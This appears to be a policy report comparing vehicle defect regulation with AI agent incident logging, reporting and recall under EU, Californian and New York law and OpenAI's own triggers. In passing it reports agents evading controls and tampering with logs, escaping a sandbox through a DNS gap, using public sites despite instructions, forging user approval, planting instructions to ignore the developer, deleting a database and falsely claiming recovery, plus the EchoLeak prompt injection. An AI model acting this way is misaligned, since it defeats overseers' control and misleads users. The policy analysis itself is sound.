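Without a log, outsiders can establish little about why an agent misbehaved. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a weakness, since fixed by Microsoft, through which an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public accounts whether the model had failed to tell the hidden instructions apart from its user's request, or had told them apart and followed them anyway.

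### When the log is already gone

Investigators can use a log only if it still exists when someone complains. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely.

Thirty days may be too short a time to keep an agent's logs. In the decade of vehicle complaints that NHTSA examined for its Toyota investigation, owners filed 64 percent within a month of the incident. If users of AI agents took as long to complain, a developer that deleted logs after a month would have lost the evidence for about a third of complaints by the time they arrived. For complaints like those that followed the publicity about Toyota in early 2010, it would have lost the evidence for more than half.

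The EU's AI Act requires logs from the high-risk systems it covers to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues think this may be too short for an attack built up gradually through an agent's memory. They also point out that the Act does not specify which details of tool use or memory a log must contain.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a default period, which the developer extends when an incident needs investigation. They would also keep logs for longer when an agent handles money, uses someone's accounts or does other risky work. This seems sensible, since storing every log for years would be expensive and would expose more people if the logs leaked. A simple way to apply the first suggestion would be to preserve the log as soon as a complaint arrives. But that would not preserve logs of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed, so the developer has to search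 for it before the default period ends.

### Where a report can go

NHTSA's defects office receives complaints, looks for patterns and can press a manufacturer to act. For AI agents, different organisations do different parts of this work, and some parts exist only as proposals.

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues designed with advice from 49 experts, addresses the first part. Someone who finds a fault that affects several companies' models may currently have to fill in a different form for each company. FLARE-AI replaces these with a single form of up to 30 questions, six of them required. The first questions cover whether the fault has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it. Another covers child sexual abuse material, so that FLARE-AI can direct those cases to the authorities. FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests where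 to send it.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduces a form for reporting AI flaws. The demonstration version, released on 1 July, delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers tried early versions on faults they had already found and suggested improvements. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

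FLARE-AI does not keep the reports, which protects the people who file them and leaves no central store for attackers to steal. But if 40 people report the same fault and send their files to different places, nobody at FLARE-AI will know there were 40. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models may have the same weakness.

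Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which an organisation collects reports about one system from the people it affects, looks for patterns over time, and acts when a pattern meets a set condition. They contrast two existing American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement that began with a pattern in the complaints. The government's vaccine reporting system is used to look for side effects that people report unusually often, and it has helped find several that way.

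The organisation in charge could be the developer, a customer or an outsider. A developer can repair the product but can ignore the results. An outside body can use publicity or a lawsuit but cannot change the product itself. A large customer is in between. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system collecting clinicians' reports about an AI product that writes up appointments. The hospital can warn its staff about the errors and press the supplier to correct them. A company whose employees use an AI agent may be even better placed, because it may hold the logs and know how many tasks the agent has done.

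Outsiders can also ask volunteers for records. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension to collect data on YouTube's recommendations. It found that the recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos that people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. Volunteers could donate agent logs in a similar way, although they may not be typical users. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no reporting system for AI in mainstream use that met their definition.

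Two public registries work from published incidents, and one of them, the Agent Incident Registry, covers only AI agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*) gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, such as news stories, court records and security advisories, and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. In 92 of these, an agent or other autonomous system failed without an attacker provoking it, and 87 of those failures harmed someone. Another 285 records came from researchers who disclosed or demonstrated a weakness, and only five of those involved actual harm. Mixing the two groups would make the proportion of harmful incidents depend mainly on how many researchers had published that year.

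The 92 failures are most useful for designing tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every InjecAgent case begins with an attacker's instruction. An agent could therefore pass them all and still delete a database when no one is attacking it.

The records contain much less than an agent log would. For all 487 records, Kumar and colleagues could not determine from the published sources which tools the agent had access to. For 390 of them, the sources did not show whether a safeguard had worked. Anyone can submit an incident to Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), but it asks for a link to a primary source, so a user who lost a folder and told nobody has no link to provide.

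The registry's checks also have limits. A curator labelled each record and a second reviewer checked it with the labels visible, so the review does not show whether two people working independently would have chosen the same labels. Sources can also be incomplete; for example, Kumar and colleagues cite Replit's deleted database as a case of real data loss, although Jason Lemkin wrote at the time that he had restored it. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and a planned process for making corrections independently of the company was not yet running when they completed the data.

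The AI Incident Database is broader. Of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, Atherton placed only 11 in the group for agents and cybersecurity. He warns that such counts partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, a large group of incidents from Kosovo appeared because he had gone back through local news there.

| | Who submits | Who checks | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
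| FLARE-AI | Anyone who finds a fault | Each organisation that receives the report | The developer, if the report reaches it |
| Aggregated individual reporting (proposed) | People affected by one system | The organisation running the scheme | The developer directly, others by pressing it |
| Agent Incident Registry | Its curators, or anyone with a published source | A curator and a second reviewer | Nobody directly, though developers can build tests from it |
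| AI Incident Database | Its editors, or anyone using its form | Its editors | Nobody directly |

None of these schemes gives the people checking an incident a right to see the agent log.

### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Privacy is a good reason not to hand over agent logs freely. An agent that manages someone's email may record medical details, salaries and passwords, including those of people who have never used the agent. Keeping these records for longer means a leak would expose more of them.

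To limit who reads private logs, a developer could let the person who complains release the relevant one. OpenAI's feedback form already accepts a conversation's identifier, which lets its staff find the records. But the user cannot consent for everyone who appears in the inbox, and some misbehaviour is never reported. To find unreported cases, a developer could have software search the logs and show staff only the parts it flags. Limits on who can read conversations will probably slow investigations somewhat, as Anthropic found in 2025, but without them many customers might not trust an agent with their files.

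Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports should use broad categories instead of free text, because an unusual story can identify the person who told it. This is reasonable for published reports, but it would be a mistake to limit investigators to the categories. A form with only categories would have recorded the GM stalls as an engine problem and lost the detail about knees touching keys. Pustozerova and colleagues allow for this by suggesting different levels of detail for publication, reproducing an incident and use in court.

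Disclosing a log may also reveal a system prompt or the scaffolding's design to competitors, and may show attackers which methods work. Pustozerova and colleagues consider an attacker who deliberately causes an incident so that the compulsory report will expose confidential information. They propose separating the evidence a company must keep from what it must disclose.

METR's experience suggests that this separation can work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and unpublished information for its risk assessment. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but without its review they would have to trust the companies.

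Fear of blame is harder to deal with. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation law, which makes some reports mandatory, requires names to be removed from them and protects the people who file them from punishment. These protections may encourage an engineer to admit a mistake, but they are less reassuring to an AI company whose main worry is that customers will sue over what the log contains.

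On 28 July 2026 METR proposed that independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder, the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This would help explain why a model tends to act in a certain way, which people often cannot tell from a log alone. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

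The first attempt was much shorter. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that two researchers from METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI's premises studying the Hugging Face attack. They published their own analysis the same week as OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI had agreed to let them in, but neither METR nor Redwood could force another company to hand over its logs.

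## When the law can force an AI system to be reported, restricted or recalled

METR and Redwood could read OpenAI's logs only because OpenAI agreed. A law can make such access mandatory. The European Union has gone furthest. Its regulators can demand records and have an AI product restricted or withdrawn. California requires companies to report a few kinds of very serious events, and New York will do so from January 2027, but neither state's AI law provides for recalls. Congress has passed no comparable law.

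### The European Union's AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with this summer's amendments marked. Article 3 defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider (usually its developer), take it out of service or disable its use. A provider that switched off an agent on its own servers would therefore be recalling it. A withdrawal only keeps a system from reaching new customers.

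The same article defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to report a serious incident to the regulator of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. It must report no later than two days after learning of an infrastructure failure or a widespread infringement, ten days after learning of a death, and 15 days after learning of any other serious incident. The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the regulator,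 it may not alter the system in a way that could hinder a later search for the cause. This limit on changes matters more for software than for cars, because a hasty update can erase the faulty version.

So far, though, this duty applies to almost no one. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, education and migration now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Article 73 probably has no practical effect until December 2027, because the postponed sections include the test for which systems are high-risk. Article 73 itself is in another chapter, and ComplexDiscovery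 notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Even after December 2027, an agent that edits code or sorts an office worker's email will not usually be high-risk.

A separate duty covers the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind that run most of these agents. Since August 2025 their developers have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, including five days for a serious security breach such as model theft.

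Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone complain to a national regulator, whether or not the AI system affected them, but the complaint must allege a breach of the Act. A driver can tell NHTSA that an engine stalled without knowing whether the carmaker broke any law.

Under Article 79, a regulator must evaluate an AI system if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the regulator must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, and can act itself if the company does not. This power extends beyond high-risk systems, but the Act places few duties on an ordinary coding agent, so an agent could delete folders every day without breaking the Act's rules.

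The AI Office will be the regulator for many agents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, gives it sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code fit that description. A company that builds an agent on another company's model stays under national regulators. Those regulators can ask the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, and the office has four months to tell them whether it will. Its powers include on-site inspections, fines and recalls.

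Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model itself. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making such a request, the Commission can demand documents and test the model. It has been able to enforce these provisions only since 2 August 2026.

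### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

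The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. One is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work), but only if this hurts somebody. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version that also includes property damage. Another is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

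The last kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the same office. They have to explain why the event qualifies, which would be hard for a user who cannot see the developer's records. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised summary each year from 2027, so a researcher will not be able to search them for similar cases, as the Wisconsin trooper searched NHTSA's website for stalling Cobalts.

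The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. By comparison, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations of NHTSA's crash-reporting order is about $139 million.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act drops the ban and follows California's law closely, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

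Here is how these laws compare with the vehicle regime:

| | US vehicles | EU AI Act | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public intake | Anyone can report any fault, and NHTSA publishes the complaint | Anyone can allege a breach of the Act | Anyone can report a critical safety incident, confidentially | Apparently as in California |
| Threshold | Unreasonable risk to safety, with no set number | Serious incident for reports, and a risk plus a breach for most product orders | Injury, catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | Much as in California |
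| Power to demand data | Information requests and regular reports | Documents, inspections and tests of models | Incident reports and risk summaries | Incident reports and safety documents |
| Power to order a remedy | Yes, though a court can overturn the order | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to notify users | Within 60 days of the defect report | Providers of high-risk systems must tell the organisations using them, from December 2027 | None | None |

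The EU's powers to order action on AI systems come closest to those in the vehicle regime. The EU is weaker at detecting problems, because no European office invites users to describe whatever went wrong and then looks for patterns in their reports.

### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals would let the federal government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of government evaluations, and leave stronger state laws in place.

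The proposals differ in how early the government would step in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is closer to how governments license medicines than to how NHTSA treats cars. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, giving them much better access to data than NHTSA investigators, who have to request it by letter and wait for a reply. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

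All three are mainly about what a model might do, and much less about faults users report after release. But the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That might help someone like the gym member whom another person's agent removed from a waiting list.

### Failures below every threshold

California's $1 billion damage threshold applies to a single incident, so smaller losses can't be added together to meet it. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 100 folders a month and each loss costs its user $2,000. At $200,000 a month, the losses would take more than 400 years to reach $1 billion, and even then they would not qualify. A forbidden payment fails the test for the same reason.

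An agent that falsely tells its user that a task succeeded would not meet the deception test either, because the test covers only deception of the developer. Neither the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database nor the agent's false claim about recovery would be reportable in California.

The EU's definition covers less severe harm. Losing years of family photographs might count as serious harm to property, if regulators accept that data is property. An agent that emails medical records to strangers may breach fundamental rights, and EU data protection law separately requires the organisation responsible to report most leaks of personal data within 72 hours. But losing an afternoon's work, making an unwanted purchase or sending a draft too early would very probably not qualify.

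Some of this is sensible, because no government office could examine every botched spreadsheet. But NHTSA can add up small numbers of complaints before anyone dies, as it did with the airbag burns in Ford Explorers. The AI laws usually require a company to report only when a single event is already serious, so a regulator may never see the minor cases that would have shown a pattern.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to classify. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's agents got around its controls and tried to tamper with logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. But this happened during a cybersecurity test, and lawyers could argue over whether the test was "designed" to provoke such behaviour. Companies will have plenty of discretion over milder cases if even the most serious known case of its kind is open to dispute.

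### A framework for deciding what to escalate

Gomez and colleagues tried to design better triggers. Their framework is for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and it borrows from public health, banking and aviation. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it outside the framework's scope, for example because it is military?
3. Did the AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even without proof of harm.
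4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The result is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) or "discard". Even an incident that causes severe harm must also cross borders to be escalated.

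The third criterion copies a rule of the World Health Organization, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. The fourth is the closest to the defects office's work. It comes from DORA, an EU regulation on computer failures in finance, which makes banks combine related incidents that have the same root cause. DORA's thresholds are also much lower than California's. They include losses above €100,000, which 50 deleted folders at €2,000 each would reach. (DORA combines several such thresholds, so passing one does not always make an incident reportable.)

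Gomez and colleagues then applied the framework to ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One of the five was the mass creation of sexual deepfakes with xAI's chatbot Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. Each image alone might have scored 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but the images qualified for escalation when grouped by their shared cause.

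The test's results on grouping are encouraging, but they provide little evidence of accuracy. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, built the framework and judged the answers, so nobody independent checked whether it selected the right cases. They also report that the deepfakes did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's written descriptions. The severity criterion requires level 4, so the assessors must have relied on their own judgement to decide that the deepfakes met it. The framework also excluded an alleged plot to make ricin, a poison, which shows how much the result depends on what the assessor knows about the AI's role.

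Their criticism of the existing laws is stronger. Most triggers in the AI Act and SB 53 require confirmed harm, but a developer may see its model help with a weapon and never learn what the user did next. SB 53 has no rule for adding incidents together, and some of the EU's terms are too vague for an engineer to test against data. The laws are also written for events with a beginning and an end, but some harm is continuous. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that required a report whenever such harm occurred would be triggered constantly.

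For harm of this sort, Gomez and colleagues propose copying how banks handle fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI regulator could accept that agents delete some files by mistake and ask for a report when the rate rises abnormally. The regulator would need a count of tasks and agreed categories of harm, but companies now describe similar harms in different terms. Gomez and colleagues argue that any trigger depends on a definition of the harm and on someone holding the data needed to apply that definition.

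The framework is meant for international emergencies, so it would not help much with ordinary agent failures. If the four cases in which agents forged a user's approval proved to share a cause, an assessor could group them, but the group would probably be rated no higher than an "alert". A domestic defects office could keep the rule for grouping cases and lower the severity threshold.

### OpenAI's own triggers

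Companies can act on much weaker evidence than the law requires. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, the first time it had paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company's own policy required a pause once a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and it had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might pose one.

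OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also introduced a time limit. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages three teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In vehicle investigations, the burden of proof falls on NHTSA, and the cars normally stay on the road while it builds its case. OpenAI's rule is practical because stopping a training run endangers nobody, though the monitoring alone uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watches.

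On 20 September, an agent in training set off a real alarm. It had found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the task ran for about another two and a half hours. If the alarm had the highest priority, the task should have ended far sooner under the 30-minute rule. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

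OpenAI set out its current rules in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central "Control Room" can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, 日本時事新聞 reports, and the output of frontier research models also stops if the Control Room fails. The faster stop would not have helped much in September if staff spent the two and a half hours deciding whether to give the order. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

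OpenAI investigates any breach of its safeguards, whether or not it did harm, which is a lower threshold than any of the laws above. Any employee can propose a case for publication. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. In one of the first six cases, agents uploaded a workbook to public websites so that other agents could fetch it, despite instructions to use only local files. In another, a model wrote 27 summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore the developer's messages. The summaries case could conceivably meet California's deception test. The workbook case almost certainly would not, and the public knows about it because OpenAI chose to publish it.

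These deadlines cover research and disclosure. Nothing as definite applies when a customer's agent deletes a folder. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists support tickets and reporting forms among the ways the company finds safety incidents. Staff then judge how severe an incident is and whether the law requires a report. The framework gives no number of complaints that would trigger an investigation or a product rollback.

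It is also unclear who could hold OpenAI to the stricter rules. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, and OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as that document. The 30-minute and 35-second rules come from blog posts, which OpenAI can change at any time. OpenAI's own *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a firmer requirement, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

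### Models that anyone can download

Every halt and rollback so far depends on a company controlling the computers that run its model. But some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can copy the model, run it privately, retrain it and pass it on under another name. The developer cannot switch those copies off.

Carmakers do not control their customers' cars either, and about a quarter of recalled vehicles go unrepaired. But each car has an identification number and, usually, a registered owner to write to. A downloaded model has neither, nobody would file early warning reports for it, and any agent logs the user kept would be on the user's own machine.

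A recall order for a downloadable model could still have some effect. The developer could publish a corrected version, and the sites that distribute models could remove the faulty one. Many people also use downloadable models through hosting services, which a regulator can find. If, for example, 80 percent of a model's use ran through such services and they all switched to the corrected version, the fix would reach a larger share of use than the share of cars repaired in an average vehicle recall, even if no private user did anything. The regulator could not reach the remaining 20 percent, which might include the people most determined to keep the faulty version. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to place security duties on hosting services as well as developers, though that proposal is aimed at cyberattacks.

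The EU has begun to adjust its rules to this. The Omnibus bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. If users get around the safeguards, the provider should fix them, but only as far as is reasonable given how it released the system, with open-source release mentioned as an example. This is realistic, but it leaves companies that gave up control of their systems with fewer duties after release. A strict rule would fit more naturally before release, when the developer can still reconsider. However, regulators would then have to judge a model on predictions, and might block a useful one for faults it would never have shown.

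One advantage of published weights for investigators is that anyone with a copy can rerun a failed task on exactly the version that failed, even years later and without the developer's permission. The company running a hosted model may retire that version within months.

### Whether AI needs a recall authority

The case for giving a US regulator power to recall AI products is that some companies would otherwise refuse to act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Replit all fixed their products voluntarily, but only after accepting that something was wrong. Tesla never accepted NHTSA's analysis of Autopilot but recalled two million cars anyway, which it very probably would not have done if the agency could only have asked. A company that withdraws a popular agent also loses customers to rivals whose agents have the same fault, and an order covering all of them would remove that disadvantage. A regulator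 could also require companies to notify affected users. Anthropic did not have to tell programmers which of their sessions its faults had affected.

Regulators already have some power over AI systems, and opponents of new laws can argue that it is enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harm from AI, but suggests that existing agencies could deal with much of the harm reported, and that a review should identify the gaps. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, made the photo company Everalbum delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with customers' pictures. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in the country for about a month in 2023. But both cases involved personal data. If a company honestly warns that its agent makes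 mistakes, and the agent then deletes files that contain nothing private, it is not obvious which agency could act.

A better objection is that AI agents can change faster than regulators investigate. An agent that changes weekly would have gone through 88 versions during an average preliminary evaluation in the auditors' 2018 and 2019 sample, so an order to withdraw version 12 would be pointless. A regulator could instead order the company to bring the rate of a particular failure, such as forbidden payments, below a stated limit in whatever version it is selling, and to switch off the payment tool until then. Waymo similarly restricted freeway driving before it had a fix.

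A mistaken order could also do more damage than a mistaken vehicle recall. Drivers can usually keep using a recalled car until it is repaired. Withdrawing a model could stop thousands of other companies' products on the same day, and going back to an older version may reopen security holes that the new one closed. A government could also misuse the power by calling a model defective because it disliked the model's answers. Limiting the power to a model's actions, such as deletions and payments, would reduce that risk, and so would letting AI developers challenge an order in court, as carmakers already can.

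Companies might disclose less if each report could lead to a recall. OpenAI published its six incidents although no law clearly required it to, and its lawyers might have advised against publishing if a regulator could have used the reports to force a product off the market. Carmakers had the same incentive to stay quiet, so Congress kept the recall power and made reporting compulsory, with penalties for failing to report.

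The most important objection at present is that nobody has agreed what a defective agent is. NHTSA could draw on a century of experience with brakes and steering, and it still lost the X-car case. A new regulator would have no comparable failure rates and few staff able to question a developer's engineers. That is a reason to start with powers to demand agent logs and task counts and to make companies warn affected users. The regulator could at first order product changes only where the logs are enough to prove a defect, such as when an agent repeatedly makes payments its users have forbidden. But it would need some power to order changes from the start, because without it companies would have little reason to settle, just as carmakers would if NHTSA could not order a recall.
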